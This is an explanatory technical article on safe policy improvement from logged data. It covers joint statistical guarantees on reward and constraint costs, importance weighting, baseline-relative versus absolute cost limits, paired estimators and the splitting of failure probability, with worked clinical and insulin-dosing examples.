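# Improving a policy from logged data without raising its cost: joint guarantees on reward and constraint cost

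## What it means to improve a policy without raising its cost

Safe policy improvement is the problem of replacing an existing decision rule with a better one, using only data the old rule produced, while keeping the chance of a worse result below a stated limit. It belongs to offline reinforcement learning, which learns to make sequences of decisions from a fixed set of past data. Early work on the problem tracked a single measure of success. But many decisions also involve some harm or expense that must not grow as success improves, so a guarantee on success alone is not enough.

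*Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) uses insulin dosing as an example, tested on a simulator of human metabolism. A person with type 1 diabetes injects insulin before a meal, and a formula called a bolus calculator sets the amount. Too little insulin leaves blood sugar high, and too much pushes it low, which can cause confusion, coma or death when severe. Suppose a doctor has chosen the calculator's settings and the patient has months of daily records. The problem is to find better settings from those records without making low blood sugar more common.

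### Policies, returns and costs

The usual model of such a problem is a Markov decision process. It has states (here the patient's blood sugar and the coming meal), actions (the possible doses), and a probability for each next state given the current state and the chosen action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Each action also yields a reward, a number measuring how well things went.

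A policy π gives a probability to each action in each state. The baseline π_b is the policy that produced the records, and a candidate is a new policy proposed to replace it. A policy's return is the sum of its rewards over time, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on each of three days gives a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. The policy's expected return is the average of this sum over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

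Cost is a second signal, recorded separately from reward and with its own discounted sum. For the diabetic patient, the reward might score how close blood sugar stays to its target, and the cost might score episodes of low blood sugar. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Pineau and colleagues, 2021) treats the general case of d signals and writes every cost as a negative reward, so that higher is always better. J_k(π) is the expected return of policy π on signal k.

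### Judging a policy that nobody has run

Comparing two policies by running both can be slow or harmful. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) notes that a treatment's outcome in crop management or clinical testing may take years to show, and that software on many separate devices is slow to patch, so a bad update can do damage for a long time. We can instead estimate a new policy's return from records of the baseline policy. *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) did this and added a confidence bound, which earlier methods of the kind had lacked.

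The basic tool is the importance weight. For one record it is the probability of the logged actions under the candidate divided by their probability under the baseline, and with several steps the ratios multiply. Records of things the candidate would do more often count for more. Take records of single meals with two possible doses. The baseline gives the small dose with probability 0.8 and the large one with probability 0.2; the candidate would give them with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6. A small-dose record then has weight 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, and a large-dose record 0.6/0.2 = 3. If ten records hold eight small doses, each with reward 0.5, and two large doses, each with reward 0.9, the estimates are:

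- baseline: (8 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.9) / 10 = 0.58
- candidate: (8 × **0.5** × 0.5 + 2 × **3** × 0.9) / 10 = 0.74, with the weights in bold

The same weights apply to the cost. If the cost of low blood sugar is 0.1 after each small dose and 0.3 after each large one, the baseline's cost is 0.14 and the candidate's is 0.22. The candidate looks better on reward but worse on cost.

Importance weighting has two weaknesses. First, the ratios multiply, so over ten meals at a ratio of 3 each, the weight reaches 3¹⁰ = 59,049, and a single record can swamp all the others. Second, the records hold no data on actions that the baseline never takes. If the candidate takes such actions and rewards are never negative, importance sampling underestimates its return. This error is cautious for a reward, but for a cost that counts upward from zero, it makes the candidate look safer than it is.

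### From an estimate to a bound

An estimate of 0.74 from ten records is weak evidence. A one-sided confidence bound accounts for this uncertainty by giving a value that the true return exceeds with a chosen probability, 1 − δ. We use a lower bound for reward because overestimating the candidate's reward can lead to a bad deployment, while underestimating it only wastes an opportunity. For constraint cost, we use an upper bound instead.

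*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) gives several such bounds. The easiest to compute comes from Student's t-test. It is the mean of the weighted returns minus t·s/√n, where s is their standard deviation, n is the number of records and t is a tabulated value that depends on δ and n. With δ = 0.05, the ten meal records give a lower bound of 0.14. A hundred records in the same proportions give 0.576, and a thousand give 0.689. The baseline's return is 0.58, which we treat as known for now, so a thousand records are enough to support the candidate on reward, but a hundred are not quite enough.

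The slack ζ is how much loss the user will accept while still counting the candidate as no worse. With ζ = 0.01, the candidate only has to clear 0.57, and a hundred records would be enough. δ limits how often the procedure may be wrong, while ζ sets how bad a result must be before it counts as wrong. With a small δ and a large ζ, the guarantee is very likely to hold but still allows a large loss.

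### The joint guarantee

Satija and colleagues combine these pieces into one condition on the new policy π, given the dataset D:

Pr( J_k(π) − J_k(π_b) > −ζ for every signal k | D ) > 1 − δ

With probability above 1 − δ, the new policy is less than ζ worse than the baseline on the reward and on every cost. The guarantee is joint because "for every signal k" is inside the probability. Separate 95 percent guarantees on reward and cost would leave up to a 10 percent chance that at least one fails, so a procedure has to divide δ among the signals or cover them jointly some other way.

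The formula compares the new policy with the baseline and sets no fixed ceiling on cost, so if the baseline's cost is very high, the new policy's cost can be nearly as high. The formula also uses the same slack, ζ, for every signal. A slack of 1 may be small for a survival score that runs from −100 to 100 but very large for a cost that seldom exceeds 2, so the user must either put the signals on comparable scales or choose a slack for each.

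In the meal example, the thousand records that support the candidate on reward count against it on cost. Its estimated cost is 0.22, with an upper bound of about 0.24 at δ = 0.05, while the baseline's cost is 0.14. A procedure that satisfies the joint guarantee must reject the candidate unless the user allows a slack of about 0.1 on cost.

### Two readings of the probability

In the formula, "given D" means that the dataset is fixed, the true environment is unknown, and the probability is over the environments that might have produced the dataset. This is the Bayesian reading, and it requires a prior, which specifies how plausible each environment was before the data were observed.

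Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues instead treat the environment as fixed and the dataset as random. If the same algorithm were run on many independently drawn datasets, at most roughly 100δ percent of the resulting policies would behave undesirably. With δ = 0.05 and a thousand hospitals that each log their own data, about fifty at most would end up with such a policy. This is a frequentist guarantee about the procedure. It doesn't give the probability that a particular policy is worse than the baseline, because that policy either is worse or isn't.

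Suppose a program checks many candidate policies on the same data, each at level δ, and keeps one that passes. Each check is valid on its own, but with two candidates the chance of keeping a bad one can reach 2δ. With twenty candidates at δ = 0.05, the bound on that chance is 100 percent, so it guarantees nothing. Guarantees from a correct Bayesian posterior still hold after this kind of search, but only on average over the environments the prior describes. If the prior is badly wrong, they can fail in the actual environment.

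Under the frequentist reading, the 95 percent applies to all uses of the procedure, including those in which it declines to change anything, so the share of deployed policies that are good can be lower. If only a hundred of the thousand hospitals obtain a new policy, fifty failures would fit the guarantee but make up half of the new policies.

The literature does not always separate the frequentist and Bayesian readings of the guarantee. Laroche and colleagues call the bounds from importance sampling frequentist and their own Bayesian, and Satija and colleagues use the same labels. Yet Satija and colleagues' proof relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far averages in randomly drawn data stray from their true values. The randomness is in the data, and the proof has no prior that would give a probability over environments. It is therefore safer to read the proven result as a statement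 about repeated datasets. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) gives the single-signal guarantee with the same ζ and δ, without conditioning on the dataset.

### Why a weighted sum will not do

A guarantee only on a combined total, reward minus λ times cost, can let cost rise. In the meal example with λ = 1, the baseline's total is 0.58 − 0.14 = 0.44 and the candidate's is 0.74 − 0.22 = 0.52. With enough data the candidate passes, even though its cost is 57 percent higher. It also passes for any λ below 2, since the reward gain of 0.16 is twice the 0.08 rise in cost. Satija and colleagues make the general point that a large enough gain on one signal can offset a loss on another, however high the confidence in the sum.

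The same thing happens with real intensive care records of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Here the cost counted treatments that clinicians had rarely given. The clinicians' own policy scored 64.78 on survival and 13.58 on cost, while a policy trained for survival alone scored 97.68 and 27.64. With equal weights, survival minus cost is 51.20 for the clinicians and 70.04 for the learned policy, so a test on this total would accept a doubling of the cost. These scores are estimates from old data; nobody treated patients with the learned policy. A policy trained on the equal-weight total beat the clinicians on both signals, with 87.17 on survival and 2.41 on cost, but the paper describes such a lucky choice of weights as rare. In its tests on 100 randomly generated grid worlds, across several settings of the weights, policies that maximized the weighted sum often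 broke the joint guarantee, and more data did not help.

In principle, a user could put a higher penalty weight on the cost, but the right weight depends on facts that the user lacks. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues illustrate this with a program that predicts job applicants' ability from their résumés and is penalized when its average errors differ between two groups. Holding the difference below 0.1 took a weight of about 4.9, which they could find only by generating far more data than a real user would have. A slack is easier to choose because it is in the same units as the cost. Penalty weights still have one legitimate use, which is to decide which policy is best among those that already meet the joint guarantee, and Satija and colleagues use them this way.

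### Where the idea comes from

The version with only a reward signal came first. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, the user chooses a minimum return and a δ, and the algorithm returns a policy below that minimum with probability at most δ. It learns a candidate policy on one fifth of the records and tests it on the rest. If the candidate fails the test, the algorithm returns "no solution found". The δ limit applies to each use of the algorithm, so the limits add up over repeated uses. The paper originally gave an upper bound of 2δ on the failure probability over k rounds, which Thomas (2017) corrected to kδ in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*. At δ = 0.05, the bound for ten rounds is 0.5.

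Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, estimated a model of the environment and looked for a policy that improves on the baseline despite the model's errors. They proved that solving their version of the problem exactly is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time. Laroche and colleagues proposed an approximate method that can be computed, in which the new policy copies the baseline wherever data are scarce. Engelen and colleagues observe that the theory still requires so many samples that researchers commonly set the number by hand.

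The extension to costs draws most on the Seldonian framework of Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues. The user specifies a measure g of undesirable behavior, which is positive when the behavior is unacceptable, and a probability δ. The algorithm's designer must then ensure that the chance of returning a solution with g above zero is at most δ. For policies, g can be the increase in cost over the baseline. The user needs to recognize a bad outcome in a record but does not need to know which policies lead to it. In ordinary machine learning, by contrast, the user has to build a prohibition on the behavior into the objective, usually as a penalty.

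When the data do not support any candidate policy, such an algorithm must be able to return a fallback, either the baseline or the message "no solution found". An algorithm that always returned the fallback would satisfy every guarantee of this kind, so a guarantee is of little interest without some account of how often the method produces a new policy. Over 200 trials in the insulin simulations, an ordinary learning method often proposed settings that made low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalized low blood sugar. The Seldonian method never did so, and it found safe improvements with one to five months of data. The paper presents these results as a proof of principle and warns against using either algorithm directly on patients.

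Satija and colleagues combined the two lines of work by comparing the new policy with the baseline on reward and every cost. There are three main ways to find a policy that meets such a standard. The first lets the new policy depart from the baseline only where records are plentiful. The second is a Lagrangian game, in which one player looks for the best policy under the current penalty on cost and the other adjusts the penalty according to whether cost exceeds its limit. The third allows any learning method to propose a policy, then applies a statistical test to that policy using records that were not used in learning.

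## Choosing the cost limit: the baseline's own cost or a fixed number

Whichever method proposes a new policy, someone first has to decide how much cost is too much. Write C(π) for the expected discounted cost of policy π. The limit on C(π) can take two forms:

- A baseline-relative threshold requires C(π) ≤ C(π_b) + ζ. The new policy may cost as much as the baseline does, plus the slack.
- An absolute threshold requires C(π) ≤ c, where c is a number that the user fixes in advance, whatever the baseline incurs.

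Satija and colleagues' joint guarantee sets the cost limit relative to the baseline policy's own cost. Constrained Markov decision processes, the usual model for maximizing one signal while holding others within limits, normally use a fixed limit.

Suppose a clinic gives each patient one of two treatments, A or B. The cost is 1 if the treatment harms the patient and 0 otherwise. A harms 10 percent of patients and B harms 5 percent. The baseline gives A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, so its cost is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.09. A candidate that gives A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4 has a cost of 0.08. With no slack, the baseline-relative limit is 0.09, so the candidate meets it.

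Every policy in this clinic has a cost between 0.05 (always B) and 0.10 (always A). An absolute limit of 0.04 is therefore impossible to meet, and a limit of 0.12 excludes no policy. But the clinic doesn't know the two harm rates, so it can't tell beforehand whether the limit it picks is impossible, useless or sensible.

### What can go wrong with each limit

The baseline always satisfies a limit set relative to its own cost, because its difference from itself is zero and doesn't need to be estimated. A procedure with such a limit therefore always has a safe policy to return, and Satija and colleagues use this fact to show that their optimization problem always has a solution. With an absolute limit, if the baseline exceeds the limit and the procedure can't certify any other policy from the data, it can only return "no solution found", and the clinic still needs a policy for treating its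 patients.

A baseline-relative limit accepts whatever harm the baseline already does, but an absolute limit requires the user to know the right number in advance, which is Satija and colleagues' main objection to it. Their experiments show how arbitrary the number can be. In a simulated 10 × 10 grid with pits, they set the limit at two steps in pits per episode. When they added more kinds of pit, they raised the limit to ten steps in each kind because the problem had become harder. They used these limits to construct a good policy, then made the baseline by blending that policy with random moves, in some runs with 90 percent of the weight on the random moves. A learned policy failed the test only if it did worse than this baseline, so the low failure rates they report don't show that the learned policies stayed within two steps.

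A baseline-relative limit can still be the more practical choice, as in the intensive care data. Each treatment that appeared fewer than ten times in the training records added 10 points to the cost, so the clinicians' cost of 13.58 amounts to roughly 1.4 rare treatments per patient. A physician would find it hard to say whether the limit should be 5 or 15, but "no more than the clinicians" is easy to understand. A fixed limit makes more sense where the number is meaningful in itself, such as a budget or a maximum dose.

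### Using both limits

A user can impose both limits, which works well if the baseline is already within the absolute one. The new policy's cost must then stay below the smaller of C(π_b) + ζ and c. With a baseline cost of 0.09, a slack ζ of 0.02 and an absolute limit c of 0.10, the new policy's cost must stay below 0.10 rather than 0.11.

Requiring a candidate to meet both limits can keep a more harmful policy in use when the baseline breaks the absolute limit. Suppose the clinic sets c = 0.07, the baseline's cost is 0.09 and the candidate's is 0.08. The candidate improves on the baseline but exceeds c, so the clinic rejects it and keeps the baseline, which harms 9 percent of patients instead of 8 percent.

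It seems better to use the baseline-relative limit to choose between the two policies, and the absolute limit to judge whether either should run without a further step, such as a doctor's review of each case. When the baseline itself exceeds the absolute limit, the algorithm should report "no solution found" to someone who can change the situation instead of silently falling back to the baseline.

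### Certifying an absolute limit by way of the baseline

Baseline bootstrapping, which lets the new policy depart from the baseline only where the data are plentiful, gives a guarantee about a difference between two policies. Satija and colleagues point out that it can also certify some absolute limits. They write the rule for returns, where higher is better. For a cost, the signs turn round, and the guarantee reads:

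C(π) − C(π_b) ≤ Ĉ(π) − Ĉ(π_b) + ξ

The hats mark costs that come from the estimated model, which takes its transition probabilities and rewards from the counts in the data. ξ is an allowance for the errors in that model. Moving C(π_b) to the other side gives a ceiling on the new policy's cost:

C(π) ≤ C(π_b) + Ĉ(π) − Ĉ(π_b) + ξ

The method can certify any absolute limit at or above the right-hand side. For a lower limit it returns "no solution found".

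The true C(π_b) is unknown, but the average cost in the data estimates it directly because the baseline produced the records. If costs lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality implies that the true cost exceeds the average of n records by more than √(ln(1/δ′)/2n) with probability at most δ′. For example, if 2,000 records give an average baseline cost of 0.20 and δ′ = 0.025, the margin is 0.03, so C(π_b) is at most 0.23. If the estimated model gives costs of 0.20 for the baseline and 0.14 for the new policy, and ξ = 0.05, the ceiling is 0.23 + 0.14 − 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.22.

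The method can certify a limit of 0.25 but not 0.15, although the new policy's estimated cost is only 0.14. The estimated saving of 0.06 is smaller than the two allowances combined, 0.08, so in this case the rule can't certify any limit below the baseline's observed cost of 0.20. ξ also grows steeply with the length of the decision sequence, so the rule is most useful for absolute limits well above the baseline's cost. The sum of the 0.025 and the probability that ξ is too small must stay within δ.

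### The baseline's cost is an estimate too

A baseline-relative limit raises a similar problem because the user has only an estimate of the limit, C(π_b). With 400 records from the clinic, the baseline's observed harm rate has a standard error of about 0.014, which is larger than the 0.01 gap between the two policies. There are three common ways to handle this.

The plug-in method treats the baseline's average as if it were exact. It computes an upper bound on the candidate's importance-weighted cost, the average of wc, where w is the importance weight and c now stands for the cost in one record. The candidate passes if this bound is below the baseline's observed average. In effect, this turns a baseline-relative limit into an absolute one, set at the average in the data. The importance sampling method in Satija and colleagues' paper works this way. They prove that, with probability at least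 1 − δ, the method doesn't return a policy whose expected return is below the baseline's average in the data. The joint guarantee is slightly different because it compares the new policy with the baseline's true expected return.

The separate method bounds each policy on its own. The candidate passes if its upper bound is below the baseline's lower bound.

In the paired method, each record contributes wc to the candidate's estimate and c to the baseline's, so it contributes (w − 1)c to the difference. The candidate passes if an upper bound on the average of (w − 1)c is below zero, or below ζ if the user allows some slack.

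In the clinic, A has a weight of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 and B has a weight of 0.4/0.2 = 2. Records without harm contribute nothing. A harmful A record, which turns up with probability 0.08, contributes −0.25 to the paired difference, and a harmful B record, with probability 0.01, contributes +1. The calculation is:

- mean: 0.08 × (−0.25) + 0.01 × 1 = −0.01
- variance: 0.08 × 0.0625 + 0.01 × 1 − 0.01² = 0.0149
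- standard deviation: about 0.122

An upper 95 percent bound is the mean plus 1.645 standard deviations divided by √n. It is expected to reach zero when n = (1.645 × 0.122 / 0.01)², or about 400 records. The same formula gives the other rows:

| Method | What varies from record to record | Standard deviation | Records needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired | (w − 1)c | 0.122 | about 400 |
| Plug-in | wc | 0.280 | about 2,100 |
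| Two independent samples | wc in one sample, c in the other | 0.401 | about 4,300 in each |

With these numbers of records, the candidate passes about half the time, because the estimate is as likely to fall above its expected value as below it. For an 80 percent chance of passing, the clinic needs about 2.3 times as many records, or roughly 920 with the paired method. The last row assumes a single bound on the difference between the two samples. If the clinic instead computes two separate bounds at 97.5 percent each and requires them not to overlap, it needs about 12,300 records.

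The paired method needs fewer records because the two estimates share most of their luck. If a log happens to contain unusually many harmful A records, both policies look worse, and the difference hardly moves. Jeunen and Ustimenko (2024), in *Δ-OPE*, express this with the usual formula for the variance of a difference:

Var(difference) = Var(candidate) + Var(baseline) − 2 × Cov(candidate, baseline)

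Cov is the covariance, which measures how much the two estimates rise and fall together. In the clinic, the variance of the difference is 0.0786 + 0.0819 − 2 × 0.0728 = 0.0149. Pairing gives a tighter bound than the candidate's estimate alone whenever the baseline's variance is less than twice the covariance.

The insulin example shows the same gain. With a hundred meal records, the candidate narrowly failed the reward test because its lower bound of 0.576 was below the baseline's 0.58, which was treated as exact. On the same records, the paired difference in reward has a mean of 0.16 and a lower bound of about 0.02, so the candidate passes.

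### When the plug-in method is too confident

If both methods use the same records, they give the same estimate of the difference but attach different margins to it. The plug-in method's margin can be too wide, which is safe but wasteful, or too narrow.

Suppose A harms 30 percent of patients, B still harms 5 percent, and the candidate always gives B. The weight is 0 for A and 5 for B. The baseline's cost is 0.25 and the candidate's is 0.05. The plug-in method gives a standard deviation of 0.50 per record, but the paired difference has a standard deviation of 0.60. The plug-in method omits the uncertainty in the baseline's average, and here the covariance is too small to offset that. As a result, its 95 percent bound on the difference holds only about 91 percent of the time.

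Under Jeunen and Ustimenko's condition, the plug-in margin for a single decision with a cost of 0 or 1 is too narrow exactly when the candidate's true cost is less than half the baseline's. Such a candidate should pass a "no worse" test anyway, but the error matters if the clinic wants to claim a particular improvement, such as "this policy cuts harm by at least 20 points".

With graded costs, the error can matter at the limit. Suppose A costs 0 or 1 with equal probability, B always costs 0.5, and the candidate again always gives B. Both policies then have a cost of 0.5. The plug-in method gives a standard deviation of 1.00, but the true value is about 1.10. As a result, a test that should wrongly conclude that the candidate has a lower cost 5 percent of the time does so about 6.7 percent of the time. The excess is small, but it violates the stated guarantee, and more data won't remove it.

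The paired method has a trap of its own. The weights average to 1, so w − 1 averages to zero, and adding a constant to every cost leaves the expected difference unchanged. It does change the spread. If the clinic in the first example logs 1 for "no harm" and 0 for "harm", the standard deviation rises from 0.122 to 0.485, and the clinic needs about 6,400 records instead of 400. Jeunen and Ustimenko's remedy is to subtract a constant β from every cost before weighting it, and they derive the value that makes the variance smallest:

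β = E[(w − 1)²c] / E[(w − 1)²]

For the harm signal this is 0.015/0.25 = 0.06, and the number of records falls slightly, to about 380. That number is the same whichever way the clinic logs the outcome. The clinic has to estimate β, and should use separate records for this if it wants the final estimate to stay unbiased.

### How well pairing works in practice

Jeunen and Ustimenko tested the paired approach on simulated recommendation problems with 5 to 15 possible actions and 800 to 1.6 million records, repeating the procedure 1,000 times. Paired estimates detected real differences more often than separate intervals did, and the version with β did best. They also ran two live trials on a short-video platform. In the first, a policy trained to maximize a lower bound on its own value raised the reward it was trained on by 0.04 to 0.27 percent. In the second, a policy trained on the paired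 bound raised it by 0.14 to 0.32 percent. The two intervals overlap, and the second is narrower partly because that trial had 14.8 million users, against 6.4 million in the first.

A test that requires more data than necessary can miss a better policy. *CSPI-MT* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2024) argues that existing safety checks often lack the statistical power to detect one, so users have to return to the baseline too often.

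A candidate that mostly copies the baseline benefits most from pairing. In *Policy Learning with Abstention*, Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2026) build candidates that choose between two treatments but follow the baseline for patients where the evidence is weak. The paired difference for those patients is exactly zero, so it adds no noise. The method then uses held-out data to put a lower bound on the improvement. In more than 2,000 simulated repetitions with δ = 0.05, it returned a policy worse than the baseline in at most 5 percent of runs. With 500 records or fewer, testing the policy that looked best in training worked better. With 1,000 or more, the abstaining method found improvements more often, and larger ones.

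Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, apply the paired difference to language models, with the reference model as the baseline. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N answers to each prompt and a scoring program picks one. Because the scorer is imperfect, a larger N can make the chosen answers worse. For each logged prompt, their method subtracts the estimated value at N = 1 from the estimated value at a given N. If no N has a lower bound on this difference above zero, the method uses N = 1. On grade-school math problems, with a model and scorer for which a large N did harm, this rule made fewer harmful choices than picking the N with the highest estimate. The guarantee covers one reward signal and is exact only in the limit of infinitely many records.

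For a sequence of decisions, the paired difference has the same form, but w is the product of the weights at each step and c is the total discounted cost. Even with pairing, this product can become very large when the sequence is long. *Sample Complexity Reduction via Policy Difference Estimation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2024) avoids the product by directly estimating how much more or less often each state occurs under the new policy than under a reference policy.

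### Drift over repeated updates

A limit set relative to the baseline's cost can rise over time if each new policy becomes the next baseline. Suppose the clinic updates its policy ten times, each time allowing a harm rate up to 0.5 percentage points above that of the policy it is running. The harm rate can then rise from 9 to 14 percent even if every test is correct. The chance that at least one test is wrong also grows with each update, and can be as high as the sum of the ten failure probabilities.

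Biostatisticians call this problem bio-creep in drug trials, where each new drug has to be "not much worse" than the last. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated it for diagnostic software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. They measured sensitivity, the share of sick people the software flags, and specificity, the share of healthy people it clears. An update was acceptable if it was better on at least one measure and at most 0.05 worse on the other.

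In one simulation, each update made one measure 0.025 worse and the other 0.0125 better, alternating between them. Two updates therefore lowered both measures by 0.0125, and ten would lower both by 0.0625. That is more than the margin, although no single update lost more than half of it. A rule that compared each update only with the last approved version allowed this decline, even though it required an improvement on one measure, and both measures ended significantly below where they began.

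If the clinic keeps its first policy as the comparator, the total loss can't exceed one slack, so harm stays at or below 9.5 percent unless a test errs. But a fixed comparator can let later updates undo earlier gains, as Feng and colleagues found in a second simulation. The proposed updates improved for fifteen rounds, then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. Comparing every update with the first version now did worst. Almost anything was better than the first version, so the rule behaved much like one that approves everything, and the software lost gains it had already made. Comparing with the latest version gave the best average accuracy here. Feng and colleagues' own rules compare each update with every version approved so far, and in the first simulation they controlled the drift without losing many good updates. An absolute limit of 10 percent would also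 help, because it would stop the clinic's drift after two releases.

Keeping an early policy as the comparator also requires suitable data, because by the tenth release the records come from the ninth policy. Jeunen and Ustimenko's estimator handles this by weighting each cost by the new policy's probability of taking the logged action minus the early policy's, divided by the probability under the policy that produced the record. It fails if the current policy has stopped taking actions that the early policy took. If the clinic no longer gives treatment A, its new records can't show what the first policy would cost today. The clinic could keep a small share of patients on the first policy, or it could rely on the old figure of 9 percent, which goes out of date if this year's patients are sicker than last year's. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary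 settings* (2020) warns that methods for controlling the error over a long series of updates have a related weakness, because they hold only if all the data come from the same distribution.

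## Dividing the failure probability between reward and several costs

The joint guarantee allows one failure probability, δ, for the reward and all the costs together. The usual approach is to divide δ equally among these d objectives and test each at level δ/d. With δ = 0.05 and five objectives, each test may wrongly pass a bad candidate at most 1 percent of the time.

This works because of the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. For d tests, this gives:

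Pr(at least one test errs) ≤ δ/d + δ/d + … + δ/d = δ

The union bound holds however the errors are related, including when they are dependent because all the objectives are estimated from the same records. If five tests each had an error probability of 0.01 and their errors were independent, the probability of at least one error would be 1 − 0.99⁵ = 0.049, just under the bound of 0.05. If the five tests always erred together, the probability would be only 0.01, and the user would have collected more data than necessary. Satija and colleagues use the equal split in their importance sampling method, with a bound at level δ/d for each of the d signals.

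### What the split costs

A stricter test needs more records. Under a normal approximation, the margin is proportional to z/√n, where z is the cut-off for the chosen level, so for a fixed margin n grows with z². Going from one objective to five moves z from 1.645 to 2.326, which doubles n. Under Hoeffding's inequality, n grows with ln(d/δ) instead. At δ = 0.05, the number of records rises by these factors:

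| Objectives | Normal approximation | Hoeffding's inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 17 | 2.8 | 1.9 |

In the clinic that chooses between treatments A and B, the paired test needed about 400 records to support a fall in harm of 0.01 with one objective, and it needs about 800 with five. Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the paired difference, from −0.25 to 1, and needs about 23,400 records for one objective and 36,000 for five. Its requirement grows by a smaller factor only because it needs so many more records for the first objective.

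These factors apply to a candidate with an even chance of passing each test. If the clinic wants an 80 percent chance on each test, the normal factors fall to about 1.6 for five objectives and 2.1 for seventeen.

### When the split is unnecessary

Suppose the clinic has one candidate, which it fixed before looking at the test data, and will deploy it only if it passes every test. Each test can then run at the full δ, however many there are. The proof is short:

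1. Suppose the candidate breaks the guarantee. Then it is unacceptably worse than the baseline on at least one objective, j.
2. The clinic deploys the candidate only if every test passes, including the test on j.
3. So Pr(deploy) ≤ Pr(test j passes) ≤ δ.

If the candidate doesn't break the guarantee, deploying it is not an error.

The union bound limits the chance that any test errs, which is a stronger guarantee than the clinic needs. A bad candidate is accepted only if the tests err on every objective where it is bad, and the chance of that is at most the chance of an error on any one of those objectives.

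Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. Saikali and Berger (1998), in *More Powerful Tests for the Sign Testing Problem*, credit the idea to Gleser (1973) and Berger (1982). An earlier version of Berger's paper, *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* (1980), contains the proof above. Its example is a buyer of upholstery fabric, which must meet separate standards for strength, colorfastness, fire resistance and other properties. The buyer tests each property at level α and accepts the fabric only if it passes every test. The chance of accepting a fabric that fails at least one standard is then at most α, however the properties are related.

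Berger also shows that the error reaches exactly α when one property just misses its standard and all the others are excellent. Running two independent tests at level 0.224 therefore doesn't keep the error below 5 percent. A candidate exactly at the limit on both reward and cost would pass both tests only 5 percent of the time, but one at the limit on cost and far better on reward would pass 22 percent of the time. Learning methods tend to propose candidates of the second kind, because they increase reward until a cost constraint stops them.

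The same logic applies to online experiments. In *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024) describe the rules Spotify uses to decide whether to release a change. In one example, the aim is to increase the minutes of music played without cutting podcast listening by more than a set margin. Podcast minutes are a "guardrail" metric, and they prove that guardrail tests need no adjustment for how many there are.

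The failure probability must be split among the objectives when success on any one of them is enough. *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), a guidance document from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), illustrates this with a drug that has no effect. If each test has a 2.5 percent chance of a false positive and the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is about 7 percent with three outcomes and 22 percent with ten.

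A user can combine the two rules when a policy must improve at least one of m benefits and worsen none of the costs, by testing each benefit at δ/m and each cost at the full δ. If the candidate worsens a cost, it passes only if that cost's test errs, which happens with probability at most δ. If it worsens no cost but improves no benefit, it passes only if at least one of the m benefit tests errs, which also happens with probability at most δ.

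All of this assumes that a test passes only when the data show that the candidate is acceptable. Spotify also runs "deterioration" tests, which raise an alarm when the data show that a metric has become worse. A candidate can pass one of these because there are too few records to detect harm. A clinic that deployed every candidate that passed such tests would have no bound on the chance of deploying a harmful one.

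### When a split is still needed

When k candidates share one test set, each bad candidate has its own chance of passing by luck, so the user should run every test at δ/k. This level still doesn't depend on the number of objectives. With δ = 0.05, ten candidates and five objectives, each test runs at 0.05/10 = 0.005, not at 0.05/50 = 0.001.

The abstention method of Sawarni and colleagues builds k candidates that follow the baseline to different degrees, tests each with failure probability δ/k and returns the first that passes. Their experiments used five candidates and δ = 0.05, so each test ran at 0.01. Schweisthal and colleagues choose among several values of N in best-of-N sampling. They compute bounds that hold for every N at once, because separate intervals would not account for choosing among the values.

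Satija and colleagues' importance sampling method also tries several candidates, mixing a learned policy with the baseline in ten proportions and returning the best mixture that passes. Their proof divides δ by the number of signals but not by the number of mixtures. With two signals and δ = 0.1, each test has an error level of 0.05, so a union bound over the ten mixtures guarantees only that the failure probability is at most 0.5. In their simulations the failure rate stayed below 0.1, probably because the mixtures are so similar that they tend to pass or fail together.

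For single decisions like the clinic's, a paired test with no slack gives the same result on every mixture of the candidate and the baseline. A mixture that follows the candidate with probability s and the baseline otherwise has a paired difference of s(w − 1)c on each record, so the mean and the standard deviation shrink by the same factor. The test results can differ between mixtures for sequences of decisions, where a policy's value doesn't change in proportion to s.

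An all-must-pass test supports only the claim that the candidate is acceptable on every objective. A hospital might also want to publish specific bounds, such as "bleeding rises by at most half a point, and kidney injury by at most one point". For five such bounds to hold together with 95 percent confidence, the hospital has to divide δ among them, because if each bound has 95 percent confidence, the chance that at least one is wrong can reach 25 percent.

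Baseline bootstrapping searches a large set of policies for the best one in the estimated model, so it chooses its candidate using the same data that support the guarantee. If every estimated transition probability and reward is within its margin of error, the guarantee holds for every policy the method could return, so there is no need to count candidates. But these margins must hold at once for every state, action and objective.

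Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions, and n the number of records for a given state and action. Satija and colleagues give two margins:

- For the next-state probabilities, the total error is at most √((2/n) · ln(2SA · 2^S / δ′)) everywhere, except with probability δ′.
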